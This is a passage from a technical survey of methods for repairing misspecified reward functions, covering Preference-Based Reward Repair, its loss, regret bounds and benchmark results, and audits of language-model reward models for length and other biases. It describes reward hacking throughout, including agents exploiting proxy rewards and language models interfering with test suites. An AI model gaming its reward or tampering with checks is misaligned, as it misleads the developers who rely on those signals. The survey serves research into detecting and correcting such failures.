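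The justification is Bayesian. If the true reward is normally distributed around r₀, the most probable reward given the answers is the one that minimises the prediction error on the comparisons plus a penalty on the squared residual. The reward therefore stays at r₀ where the answers provide no evidence. In practice, Cao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a limit that keeps the residual between −1 and 1. A residual that small could not lower a playground's reward from 7 to −1, so they first scaled down any starting reward with a large spread.

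They tested the method on simulated robot tasks, such as pressing a button or opening a door, and used a program to compare the clips. They usually collected 50 comparisons every 5,000 training steps, for a total of 5,000 comparisons. When they collected only five at a time, for a total of 500, the success rate of PEBBLE, a standard method that learns the whole reward from comparisons, fell below 60%. The residual method, which started with a reward from a designer or a language model, still succeeded at least 85% of the time.

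The residual method also performed better when some answers were wrong. When 10% of the answers about the button task were wrong, the residual method with a designer's starting reward succeeded 99% of the time, while a method that learned from scratch succeeded 16% of the time. When 15% were wrong, the rates were 46% and 2%.

On two of the tasks, agents trained on a starting reward alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, while the full method reached 100%. It also reached 100% when the researchers reversed the sign of the starting reward, r₀. Because the residual network takes r₀ as an input, it can learn that low values go with preferred behaviour and offset them. This works only if r₀ is small enough for the residual to outweigh it.

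Five volunteers gave 400 comparisons for a task in which the robot opens a window, and the residual method again learned faster than PEBBLE. The screen showed a total reward above each clip for reference, so the answers may not reflect the volunteers' judgement alone. The researchers also transferred policies from simulation to a physical robot arm. After 600,000 training steps and about 6,000 comparisons made by a program, the arm picked up a block and carried it to a target in 85% of trials with the residual method and in none with PEBBLE. *CoRe* (2026) learns a similar residual from a vision-language model's judgements of videos.

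Most of these starting rewards were incomplete but encouraged behaviour that helped with the task. For example, one rewarded the arm only for moving its hand towards the object. An agent trained on such a reward makes some progress, so people can say which of its attempts went better.

When a proxy leads to reward hacking, people have less to compare. In the three-route example, an agent trained on the proxy takes A on every trip, so people learn nothing about B or C by comparing its trips. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw a similar problem when they applied the residual method to the tomato-watering robot. The robot headed for the sprinkler in every run, and the judge preferred runs that passed more tomatoes on the way. The correction therefore raised the reward along that path, and the robot never explored the rest of the grid.

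### Adding a reference policy

Their own method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, compares the agent's runs with those of a reference policy, which can be a simple set of rules or whatever policy was in use before. The reference policy doesn't have to be good, as long as its behaviour contrasts usefully with the agent's. The correction g(s, a, s′) depends on the state, the action and the next state, and starts at zero everywhere. The method then repeats four steps.

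1. Train an agent on the current reward, r_proxy + g.
2. Record several runs of this agent and several of the reference policy.
3. Ask a person to compare the agent's runs with the reference runs.
4. Fit g again, using all the answers collected so far.

The original proxy never changes. In each round, the program trains a new network for the correction, g, from scratch, so an early mistake in g can affect later rounds only through the answers. The method needs few answers if the correction is simpler than the full reward. For example, a driving reward may have to cover speed, comfort, fuel and safety, while its only serious error concerns playgrounds.

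### Why only the rejected run loses reward

Training with the usual loss can fit a human preference either by raising the preferred run's reward or by lowering the rejected run's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed a loss that favours lowering the rejected run's reward.

They first divide the comparisons into those where the original proxy agrees with the person and those where it doesn't. Let τ_pref be the run the person preferred and τ_rej the one the person rejected, and let g(τ) be the total correction along a run. The loss is

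−Σ log σ(r̂(τ_pref) − r̂(τ_rej))
+ λ₁ × average over agreements of [g(τ_pref)² + g(τ_rej)²]
+ λ₂ × average over disagreements of g(τ_pref)²,

where r̂ is the return under the corrected reward.

- The first line is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which becomes smaller as the corrected reward ranks the preferred run further above the rejected one.
- The λ₁ penalty keeps corrections near zero on both runs when the proxy already ranked them correctly. It assumes that a proxy that ranks two runs correctly also gives them roughly the right rewards.
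- The λ₂ penalty applies where the proxy ranked the runs wrongly. It keeps the correction near zero on the preferred run but leaves the rejected run free, so the cheapest way to satisfy the answer is to lower the rejected run's reward.

Both weights start at 10, and the program divides them by the number of agreements collected. The penalties therefore shrink as answers accumulate, and the program can eventually raise rewards if the answers support doing so.

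Suppose the reference driver always takes route C. The agent takes route A, and the person prefers C to A. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each route have its own correction.

| Reward function | A | B | C | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original proxy | 10 | 6 | 3 | A |
| Repaired with the Bradley-Terry loss alone | below 6.5 | 6 | above 6.5 | C |
| Repaired with the full loss | below 3 | 6 | about 3 | B |
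| True reward | 2 | 5 | 4 | B |

The Bradley-Terry loss alone lowers A's return and raises C's by equal amounts. The two cross at 6.5, which puts C above B, so the agent copies the reference driver. In the next round, the person would see two trips along C and have nothing to correct. With the full loss and a λ₂ of 10, C's correction stays below about 0.05, so A's return has to fall below 3. B then has the highest return, so the agent takes the best route after one comparison, even though the person has never seen a trip along B.

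Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw the same failure in the tomato grid. When they used the Bradley-Terry loss alone, the robot learned to visit the three tomatoes on the reference policy's path and did not explore the others.

The comparison can also help locate the error. If C begins on the same main road as A, that stretch cancels out. The λ₂ penalty discourages changes to the rest of C, so the program has to correct the reward for A's shortcut across the playground. If the two routes had no road in common, the program could lower the reward for the main road instead.

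All this assumes that the person answers correctly, which has a probability of 88% for A and C under the Bradley-Terry model. If she picks A by mistake, the pair counts as an agreement, and the λ₁ penalty keeps A's reward inflated. The agent takes A again in the next round, so the person gets another chance to reject it, but the mistaken answer stays in the data.

### Which errors do harm

The loss works best when the proxy's errors are overestimates. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call a proxy overly optimistic if

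r_proxy(s, a, s′) ≥ r_true(s, a, s′)

for every possible step. They argue that most known cases of reward hacking fit this description. Designers misjudge how small rewards add up, as in a racing game where the agent circles through the same checkpoints forever instead of finishing, or they fail to foresee that an agent will exploit a bug.

Taken literally, the definition is both too strict and too loose. It excludes the three-route proxy, which gives C a return of 3 instead of 4, even though one comparison repairs that proxy. Adding a large enough constant to every reward makes any proxy optimistic without changing the agent's behaviour, at least when all runs have the same length. The definition should instead depend on whether the proxy overrates bad behaviour relative to the best behaviour.

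Shang and colleagues give some theoretical support for focusing on overestimates. They identify two kinds of harmful error in policy gradient training, and in both the proxy gives a bad output too much reward. In the more familiar kind, the bad output scores higher than the best one, so an agent that maximises the proxy produces the bad output.

In the other kind, the bad output gets a middling reward. Suppose the best output earns 1, and the proxy gives a bad one 0.8 when its true reward is −1. A perfect optimiser would still choose the best output, so the proxy isn't misspecified. But if the starting policy produces the bad output far more often than the best one, training can shift probability to the bad output and leave it there for a very long time. Comparison with a reference policy could expose this error too, because it uses runs of the trained agent, even if that agent got stuck.

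Shang and colleagues showed a similar effect with a small language model that had to satisfy two constraints, such as starting its response with a verb. One reward function gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When one constraint was noticeably easier at the start, half points could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both reward functions tended to work well. Half points can also help, for instance when the model almost never satisfies both constraints at first.

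The repair can overshoot, but this matters less because underestimates are usually benign. After a single answer, the loss allows A's estimated return to fall far below its true value of 2. An agent that avoids A as a result does no worse, as long as better routes are available.

Unlike the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, Shang and colleagues' harm-aware accuracy doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the rejected output scores below the language model's current average, because training won't reinforce that output anyway. In tests with four language models and 13 reward models, its correlation with the improvement in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings, so a designer can't yet rely on it to predict which of two reward functions will train the better agent.

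However, some underestimates are harmful. If the proxy reward for the best output is too low, the agent may never learn to produce it, and lowering the rewards for other outputs may not fix this.

### One comparison instead of fifty

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues constructed a case that shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. An agent takes one of n actions, a₁ to aₙ, and the run ends. The proxy ranks a₁ first and aₙ second, but aₙ is actually best and a₂ is second best. The reference policy always takes a₂, and the person never makes a mistake.

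The agent takes a₁, the person prefers a₂, and the program lowers the reward of a₁ below that of a₂. The agent then takes aₙ, which is optimal, so one comparison was enough. If the program instead picked two actions at random each time, it could correct a₁ only when the pair included a₁, which happens with probability 2/n. It would then need n/2 comparisons on average, or 50 with 100 actions.

This calculation assumes that every comparison with a₁ exposes the error, which is true if a₁ is the worst action. If a₁ is really the third best, only its comparisons with a₂ and aₙ expose it. These are two of the 4,950 possible pairs, so random selection would take 2,475 comparisons on average.

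The example is persuasive largely because the competing method is weak. If a₁ is the worst action, comparing it with any other action exposes the error, so a program that compared the agent's choice with a random alternative would also need only one comparison. The saving then comes from showing the person what the agent does. A reference policy helps more when a₁ is better than most of the alternatives, because it supplies an action better than a₁. In either case, one correction is enough only because the proxy already ranks the best action second.

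### A bound on the total loss

A more general result concerns the regret that builds up while the program is still asking questions. It builds on Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, who studied programs that learn a reward entirely from comparisons. In each round, the program runs two policies, π₁ and π₂, and a person says which run was better. The regret after T rounds is

R(T) = Σₜ [J(π*) − ½(J(π₁) + J(π₂))],

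where π* is the best policy and J is the true expected return. It measures how much return the program gives up by running these policies instead of the best one.

Pacchiano and colleagues assume that a run's return is a weighted sum of d known features, with unknown weights, and that people answer according to the Bradley-Terry model. Their program keeps a list of all policies that could still be optimal given the answers so far. From this list, it picks the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain. If δ is the difference between their expected features, the uncertainty is

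√(δᵀ V⁻¹ δ),

where V is a matrix that grows with every comparison, in the directions in which the compared runs differed. With a single feature, a δ of 2 and a V of 100 give an uncertainty of 0.2. When V reaches 400, it falls to 0.1.

If the program knows how actions affect states, the regret provably grows at most in proportion to d√T, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound on average regret per round therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many comparisons. If the program also has to learn how actions affect states, the bound on total regret still grows with √T but also depends on the number of states and actions.

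Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proved that a version of their repair method has the same bounds, multiplied by a constant C₁. This version compares the agent with the reference policy only if both could still be optimal and the uncertainty about the pair is more than 1/C₁ of the largest uncertainty among the available pairs. Otherwise it compares the most uncertain pair, as Pacchiano and colleagues' program does. The method stops using a mediocre reference policy once the answers have shown that the policy can't be optimal, so in the long run the guarantee depends mainly on the older strategy.

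The regret bounds do not cover the version that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested on the benchmarks. They set C₁ to zero because listing all the policies that could still be optimal is intractable when the reward is a neural network. This removes the fallback, so the program always compares the agent with the reference policy. The tested version could not satisfy the bound anyway, because half of its comparison runs come from the reference policy. If the reference driver takes C, with a true return of 4 when the best is 5, the regret grows by at least 0.5 per round however well the agent drives. This regret wouldn't matter to someone who cares only about the final agent, but because of it the theorem can't explain the benchmark results.

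They tested the version with the fallback on three random problems, each with six states, three actions and four steps per run. Over 50,000 rounds, the regret grew more slowly than √T. But they had to use a far smaller margin of uncertainty than the theorem's, because the full margin would not have ruled out any policies in a feasible number of rounds. The best policy stayed on the list throughout, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this with the smaller margin. The bound describes how regret grows over a very long time, so it is little help in predicting what 50 or 500 answers can achieve.

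### No worse than the reference policy

Another theorem concerns the version without the fallback. It states that if the agent's policy is the same after a round of repair as before it, then

J_true(π_agent) ≥ J_true(π_ref).

The proof assumes that all runs start in the same state and that the person compares every run the agent could produce with every run the reference policy could produce. It also assumes that the penalties in the loss shrink to zero and that the repaired reward agrees with all of the person's answers. Finally, the person must make no mistakes and must judge by regret, which here means how far the decisions in a run fall short of the best ones, so bad luck doesn't count against a run.

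An agent that is optimal under the repaired reward has zero regret under it on all its runs, and no run can have less. Under that reward, each of the agent's runs therefore ranks at least as high as every reference run. Since the repaired reward agrees with all the person's answers, the person must rank the runs the same way, so the agent's true return can't be lower than the reference policy's. This argument requires that retraining leave the policy unchanged, because the person's answers are about the previous round's agent, and a new policy hasn't yet been compared with the reference. The theorem doesn't establish how many rounds the policy takes to settle.

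Under these conditions, the repaired reward no longer leads to reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, because the agent does at least as well as the reference policy. The reward is also unhackable as Skalse and colleagues define it, but only with respect to the agent's policy and the reference policy. It can still be misspecified, and the guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor. For example, an agent can drive better than a bad reference policy and still drive badly.

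Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say this theorem covers the version they tested. That version meets the theorem's conditions on the fading penalties and the missing fallback, but not its conditions on the answers, because in the benchmark experiments a program judged a sample of runs by their returns and made random mistakes. They acknowledge that judging by regret is a strong assumption for whole runs, although earlier research supports it for short clips. The theorem is best read as explaining why the method should work when the answers are clear and plentiful.

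### Where the repair stops short

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also give a counterexample in which the method never finds the best policy. An agent can move to one of four states, s₁ to s₄, and the reference policy goes to s₃. The agent first goes to s₁. The person prefers s₃ to s₁, so the program lowers the reward for s₁, and the agent goes to s₄ instead. The person prefers s₄ to s₃, as the proxy predicted, so the program leaves the reward unchanged. The agent keeps going to s₄, even though s₂ would be better.

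The same thing happens if the car has a fourth route, D, with a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 8. After the person rejects A in favour of C, the car takes B. The person then prefers B to C, and the proxy also ranks B above C, so the car settles on B, with a true return of 5, and nobody ever sees a trip along D. More comparisons of B with C would not help, even if every answer were accurate. The final policy is better than the reference policy, as the theorem guarantees, but the proxy still underestimates D.

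The fallback is meant for such cases. If the program detected that D might still be the best route, it could request a comparison that includes D. A different reference policy could also solve the problem. If the reference driver took D, the person would reject A, then B, then C, and the program would lower each below 1, so the agent would take D after three comparisons. However, elimination can be slow. If there were 100 routes and the proxy ranked the best one last, it would take 99 comparisons if the person's answers about one route gave the program no information about the others.

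## How many comparisons the repair experiments used, and what they found

In their tests of Preference-Based Reward Repair, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collected comparisons in large batches. In each round they recorded the same number of runs from the agent and from the reference policy, and a program compared every agent run with every reference run. Nineteen runs from each policy give 19 × 19 = 361 comparisons.

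| Environment | Runs from each policy | Comparisons per round | Total after two rounds | Comparisons needed to rank one round's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 19 | 361 | 722 | about 150 |
| Traffic | 19 | 361 | 722 | about 150 |
| Insulin | 39 | 1,521 | 3,042 | about 380 |
| Pandemic | 79 | 6,241 | 12,482 | about 930 |

### In what sense the budgets are small

If a person took 20 seconds over each comparison, one round would take two hours for the tomato grid or the traffic task, eight and a half hours for insulin and 35 hours for the pandemic. These numbers of comparisons are small only relative to the number needed to learn a whole reward function. In the tomato grid, the proxy is the true reward plus an unearned reward for standing at the sprinkler, so the error concerns a single cell. Someone who watched the robot stand there could probably have identified the error after one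 run.

Many of the answers are also redundant. The 361 comparisons in a round involve only 38 different runs, which a consistent person could rank with about 150 comparisons.

Each round requires training a new agent, which is slow, so the researchers made the batches large enough to limit the number of rounds and small enough to show differences between methods. They did not choose the batch sizes to save human effort. Since they measured performance only after complete rounds, their results can't show whether 30 comparisons would have worked as well as 361.

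These budgets exclude the feedback used for tuning. Before the tests, the researchers chose the learning rate, network size and other settings from 48 combinations, using comparisons that included runs of an agent trained on the true reward. A designer who lacks the true reward could not record such runs. The researchers tuned the methods that learn from scratch in the same way, so the tuning doesn't obviously favour repair, but it qualifies their statement that their method never uses privileged information.

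### The competing methods

One competing method learns the whole reward function from comparisons and selects them by ensemble disagreement, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. It trains five reward networks on the same answers, starting each from different random weights. It then records up to 200 runs of the current agent, which alone make up to 19,900 pairs, and adds runs of the reference policy. For every pair, each network predicts the probability that the person prefers the first run. The person then compares the pairs for which these predictions vary most.

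Suppose the five predictions for one pair are 90%, 90%, 50%, 10% and 10%. Their variance is 0.128, so the pair is a good candidate. If all five networks predict 50%, the variance is zero and the program skips the pair. Like the information-gain rule, this avoids questions that the person could answer only by guessing. The method's weakness is that networks trained on the same answers can make the same mistake. Their predictions then agree, so the program skips the pair.

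The second competitor is the residual method of Cao and colleagues, which keeps the proxy and learns a correction. Here it used an ensemble of three networks and chose among runs of the current agent. Two further methods, one learning from scratch and one learning a correction, compare the agent's runs with reference runs and also penalise the agent for departing from the states and actions of the reference policy. The last competitor uses only this penalty, without comparisons. Tuning the penalties with the true reward gave these three methods an advantage they would not have in practice.

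### Results over nine seeds

The researchers scaled all results so that the reference policy scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores 1. After two rounds, the repaired rewards produced better agents than every competing method in the tomato grid, the insulin task and the pandemic task. In traffic, repair tied with learning from scratch. Repair eventually did much better than the reference policy in all four environments, although the theorem guarantees only that it will do no worse.

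These results came from three independent runs of the whole procedure, each with a different random seed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later ran six more for each method that uses comparisons, with fewer rounds in every environment except the tomato grid. They then averaged the middle five of each method's nine results. By this measure, repair was significantly better than every competitor in at least one round in each environment except traffic. No competitor was significantly better than repair once the comparisons had begun, and from the second round on, repair's average was always at least as high as every competitor's.

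The consistent ordering across rounds and environments is stronger evidence than significance in a single round, which is a lenient standard. Discarding extreme results keeps one unusual run from distorting the average, but it also hides failures. If two of the nine repairs had gone badly wrong, the reported average would hardly have changed, even though a designer who repairs a reward function once would have about a two in nine chance of such a failure.

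The tie in traffic may mean that the traffic reward is easy to learn. The researchers also tested learning from scratch with published improvements, such as PEBBLE's practice of first training an agent to visit as many different states as possible. Another improvement rewards the agent for entering states where the reward networks disagree. With it, learning from scratch matched repair in traffic after one round, but repair still did better at the start in the other three environments. The researchers suspect that broad exploration is wasteful in a task like insulin dosing, where most unfamiliar treatments harm the patient and comparing two harmful ones gives little information about what a good one looks like.

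### Two failures in the tomato grid

The tomato grid is simple enough to show why the competitors failed. After five rounds, or about 1,800 comparisons, the method that learned from scratch had been trained on many pairs in which the better run visited tomatoes more often. Its learned reward treated every entry into a tomato cell as good, while the true reward counts only the first visit, when the robot waters the plant. The trained robot stayed with a single tomato. If the learned reward were 1 for every step on a tomato cell, staying there would collect nearly 100 in a 100-step run, while a robot that toured all nine tomatoes would collect less because it would spend many of its steps walking between them.

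The next comparisons could correct this mistake or introduce another. The method's performance in the grid rose and fell from round to round, and someone without the true reward would not know when to stop. Repair avoided this problem because the proxy already counted each tomato once, so repair did not have to learn this from the comparisons.

The residual method failed for a different reason. It compared only runs that headed for the sprinkler, so it learned to value the three tomatoes on the way and never explored the top half of the grid. More comparisons of such runs would not have helped. The researchers also kept Cao and colleagues' limit on the size of the correction, which may have made a large error harder to cancel.

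When given the repair method's loss function, the residual method matched the repair method only in the traffic environment. The loss can lower the reward for bad behaviour only when the comparisons include better behaviour.

### Which parts of the method matter

The reverse test kept the comparisons with the reference policy but used only the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Performance was lower and much less stable in all four environments. Removing just one of the two added penalties hurt performance only in the pandemic and insulin tasks. The penalty for pairs that the proxy already ranked correctly mattered more in the pandemic task, and the penalty for pairs that it ranked wrongly mattered more in the insulin task. In the tomato grid and traffic tasks, either penalty alone was enough, so success there doesn't depend on lowering only the rejected run's reward.

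The researchers also tried using half of each batch for comparisons between two runs of the agent. This made learning slower or less stable, although in the pandemic task it eventually produced a better agent. Early in a repair, all the agent's runs tend to share the same fault, so comparing them can't reveal it. Once the worst error is gone, such comparisons may help refine the agent's behaviour.

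More surprisingly, performance was largely unchanged when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network, so the reference policy hardly had to be competent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that the states and actions it covers are what matter, and that a usable reference policy should therefore be available for many tasks. This is encouraging, but the result probably depends on how extreme the original failures were, because even aimless behaviour can look better than blocking a ramp or neglecting a patient.

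Suppose instead that the agent takes a route worth 4 when the best is worth 5 and nearly all others are worth less than 2. A random driver would lose almost every comparison, the proxy's ranking would match the person's each time, and the comparisons would not reveal the error.

### Proxies with other kinds of error

The loss function works best when the proxy overrates bad behaviour, so the researchers also tested three proxies that they describe as pessimistic.

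In the tomato grid, the new proxy penalised visits to three of the nine tomatoes. Repair still led to a nearly optimal policy but needed more comparisons than before. This fits the analysis by Shang and colleagues, which found that an agent can fail to learn the best behaviour when the reward for it is too low. In traffic, the proxy left out the reward for vehicle speed, the main measure of traffic flow, and one round of 361 comparisons was enough to repair it.

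The pandemic proxy reduced the penalty for critical cases to a twentieth of its true size. Shrinking a penalty can only raise the reward for a step, so this proxy is overly optimistic by the researchers' own definition. They count it as pessimistic because it undervalues policies that prevent critical cases through stricter lockdowns. Its successful repair therefore provides little evidence about repairing underestimates, which leaves two real tests of such repairs.

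In the most extreme test, the proxy was a random neural network that carried no information about the task. Repair did not reach near-optimal performance in the tomato grid, and the researchers recommend learning from scratch in such cases. Nobody has measured how much of a proxy can be wrong before learning from scratch requires fewer comparisons than repair.

### Training a new agent on the repaired reward

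A designer may want to reuse a repaired reward function, perhaps with a larger network or a better algorithm. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can fail. Usually, one agent, the sampler, trains on the reward function while it is being learned and supplies the runs for comparison. The researchers froze the finished reward function, trained a new agent on it from random weights, and scored both agents by the true reward.

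One test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The researchers varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they learned ten reward functions and trained five new agents on each. When the sampler trained for longer, it performed better, but the new agents performed worse.

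They suggest that a well-trained sampler produces mostly good runs, so the comparisons provide little information about how to get from bad behaviour to good, which a new agent has to learn. The effect did not appear in their small grid worlds, so it may depend on the task.

One of those grids, which had two rooms joined by a doorway, showed another cause. The true reward was for staying in one of the rooms. The sampler rarely visited the other, so the comparisons barely constrained the reward there, and a single network sometimes gave one of its cells a falsely high reward. Some new agents did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as its sampler. The networks tended to make different mistakes in the rarely visited room, so averaging reduced the falsely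 high rewards. An ensemble can therefore make a reward function safer to reuse, as well as help to choose questions.

McKinney and colleagues argue that if a method's reward function can't train a new agent, the method has learned a policy rather than a reward function. In their tests, a program acted as the judge and the true rewards were simple. They caution that the remedies may not work on larger tasks.

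Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeated this kind of test with their repaired rewards. New agents with different random seeds did nearly as well as one could hope in the traffic, insulin and pandemic environments. One likely reason is that the repair method trains a new agent in every round, so a fault in the reward function that one agent doesn't reveal soon shows up in another's behaviour. The test may also have been easier than the earlier one. During repair, agents in these three environments always start from the reference policy's weights. If the new agents did too, they never had to start from random behaviour.

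The researchers then trained the agents for longer than they had during repair. The agents improved in the pandemic task and held steady in traffic, but in insulin dosing they eventually found an error that the repair had missed. The researchers advise training a new agent for the same number of steps as during the repair. This doesn't help someone who switches to a faster algorithm, which can search for errors more thoroughly in the same number of steps. Comparing a few of the new agent's runs with reference runs would be a more direct check.

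### Why the judge compared whole runs

A program answered all the questions in these repair experiments, which is common practice. McKinney and colleagues did the same, and *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) also uses a known reward function to simulate human answers. Muslimani and colleagues point out that most methods that learn from comparisons assume people tend to prefer the run with the higher total reward.

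In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox and colleagues tested that assumption on people. Participants recruited online learned to steer a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and most moves cost one or two, depending on the road surface. Each participant then judged 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

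They compared summed reward with regret, which in a task without chance is

regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards + V(end)],

where V is the best return obtainable from a state. Suppose each step costs 1 and the van starts five steps from its goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other two steps away. Both clips have a total of −2. The first ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, while the second ends seven steps away and has a regret of 4. Summed reward predicts that people are indifferent, and regret predicts that 98% prefer the first clip.

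Regret predicted the answers better than summed reward did. Its average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for tossing a coin. Even among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to favour the clip that left the van better placed. But neither model was very accurate. An error of 0.57 is equivalent to giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 57% each time, and 0.62 is equivalent to 54%. Part of the error is unavoidable, because participants could answer that two clips were equally good, which neither model allows for.

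Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore avoided labelling short clips by summed reward. They would have preferred regret, but computing it requires the best possible return from every state, which is impractical in these simulators. They instead used complete runs with the same start and end, for which the two measures agree if chance plays no part. But an answer about a 300-step traffic run doesn't show which steps were bad, and they suspect this explains some of the variation in their results.

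Their argument doesn't cover the insulin task. The program compared pieces of 1,920 steps in that task, a third of a run each, and one piece can leave the patient in a much worse state than another. They had set out to avoid labelling such pieces by summed reward. The judging program also discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so after about 460 steps a reward counts for less than 1% of its value. In effect, the program judged each piece by its first quarter. A doctor would presumably care at least as much about the patient's state at the end.

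### How often the simulated judge was wrong

In the Bradley-Terry model, the error rate depends on the difference between the two returns. With a difference of 2.2, the comparison is right 90% of the time, and with a difference of 10, it is wrong about once in 22,000 times. In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic results, the reference policy and the agent trained on the proxy differ by about 55,000. Discounting reduces such a gap but leaves it in the thousands. If the judging program used returns on this scale, it almost never misjudged a blocked ramp or the worst insulin policies. Returns in the tomato grid are much smaller, so errors are more common there.

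The researchers varied the simulated judge's error rate in the tomato grid by dividing every difference in return by a temperature T. At a T of 1.1, a pair that the judge would otherwise get right 90% of the time comes out right 88% of the time, and the repair worked as well as before. At a T of 2, the 90% falls to about 75%, and performance declined. The researchers did not run this test in the other three environments, where comparisons may have been easiest for the simulated judge but would be hardest for a real one.

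Random errors also leave out what may be the most likely human mistake, which is to overlook the same thing the reward's designer overlooked. The pandemic proxy ignores the political cost of lockdowns because its imagined designer forgot about it. The simulated judge's calculation always includes that cost because it uses the complete true reward. A person comparing two epidemics on a screen might forget it too, and would then confirm the proxy's error in round after round.

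Evidence about how many answers real people need to give comes from other tasks. Knox and colleagues divided their 1,812 answers into ten sets of about 181 and learned a reward function from each. Every reward function led to a nearly optimal delivery policy, whichever preference model they used. With sets of 18 to 90 answers, the regret model succeeded more often than the summed-reward model. These sets contain fewer answers than a single round of repair, but the reward was a weighted sum of a few known features, and the participants had learned their dollar values beforehand. The researchers had also chosen some of the pairs to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than acting at random when those pairs were left out.

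The closest evidence for methods that start from a proxy comes from Cao and colleagues' window-opening task, in which five volunteers gave 400 comparisons. In Brown and colleagues' pilot study, a test built from real preferences was at most 72% accurate. As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have replicated the repair experiments or published a reply to them. A small first replication could use the tomato grid, because a run lasts only 100 steps and anyone can see which plants the robot has watered.

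## Finding errors in the rewards that train language models (2025 and 2026)

Most of the methods so far come from control tasks, such as steering cars or dosing insulin. Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, using two kinds of proxy reward. For open-ended tasks such as giving advice, the proxy is usually a reward model, a language model whose last layer outputs a single number. Developers train it with the Bradley-Terry loss on people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. For mathematics and programming, the proxy can be an ordinary program, such as a test suite that runs the submitted code.

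A reward model can learn to reward anything that tends to distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones. If people often choose longer answers because those answers are more complete, the model may learn to reward length itself. A test suite avoids this problem because it isn't learned from people's choices, but it may check too little or leave the language model a way to interfere with the tests.

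Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use a definition of a hack that fits both kinds. An output o to a prompt q is a hack if

r_proxy(q, o) > r_true(q, o).

This definition applies to single outputs, unlike the earlier ones, which compare whole policies, so researchers can use it to count hacks. It makes sense only if both rewards use the same scale, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

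### Measuring what a reward model rewards

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, compared two small open reward models. One of them had trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic with 160,800 human comparisons of dialogues, and the other was an earlier version that had not. GPT-4-turbo marked every dialogue for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were what the dataset was meant to teach. The other 17, such as eloquence, were not. The researchers then fitted a regression,

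r(t) = α + Σ β_f · [dialogue t has feature f] + error,

where α is a separate constant for each pair of dialogues, which absorbs the effect of their shared prompt. The coefficient β_f, which they call the feature imprint, estimates how many points feature f adds to the reward when the other features stay the same.

The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the earlier model and 2.09 in the later one, whose rewards ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so the later model still gave extra reward for eloquence. This may not be an error, since eloquent answers may also be better in ways that the 19 features don't capture. The method can't detect a bias towards an unlisted feature.

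Revel and colleagues also measured what they call alignment resistance, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the dialogue that the person rejected. It was 43% for the earlier model and 26% for the later one, which had been trained on these pairs. In 8% of pairs, the earlier model agreed with the person and the later one did not. When the researchers rewrote dialogues in a more positive tone, the disagreement often got worse.

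Many of these disagreements may come from errors in the human labels. GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where both reward models agreed with it, but on only 34% of the pairs where both disagreed with it. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of the same dataset's test split, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs to be mislabelled. If that rate held for the whole dataset, even a perfect reward model would have a resistance of 18%. The rate is uncertain, because three AI judges were unanimous on only 48% of the pairs they checked. Resistance is therefore a poor measure of how wrong a reward model is, though it can show where to look for errors. About 42,000 pairs are in dispute, so a person could recheck only a sample.

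### Five reward models and their biases

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *One Bias After Another*. They changed one property of an answer without changing its correctness, then checked whether the reward changed. The five reward models they tested included Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a public ranking, and DeBERTa, an older model of the same type as those in *SEAL*.

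The test for length bias paired an incorrect answer to a school mathematics problem with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or verbose (477 words). The table shows how often each reward model gave the correct answer the higher score.

| Reward model | Correct answer is concise | Correct answer is verbose | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
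| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa did better than guessing only when the correct answer was also the longer one. The four newer models favor shorter answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and they seem to have overcorrected.

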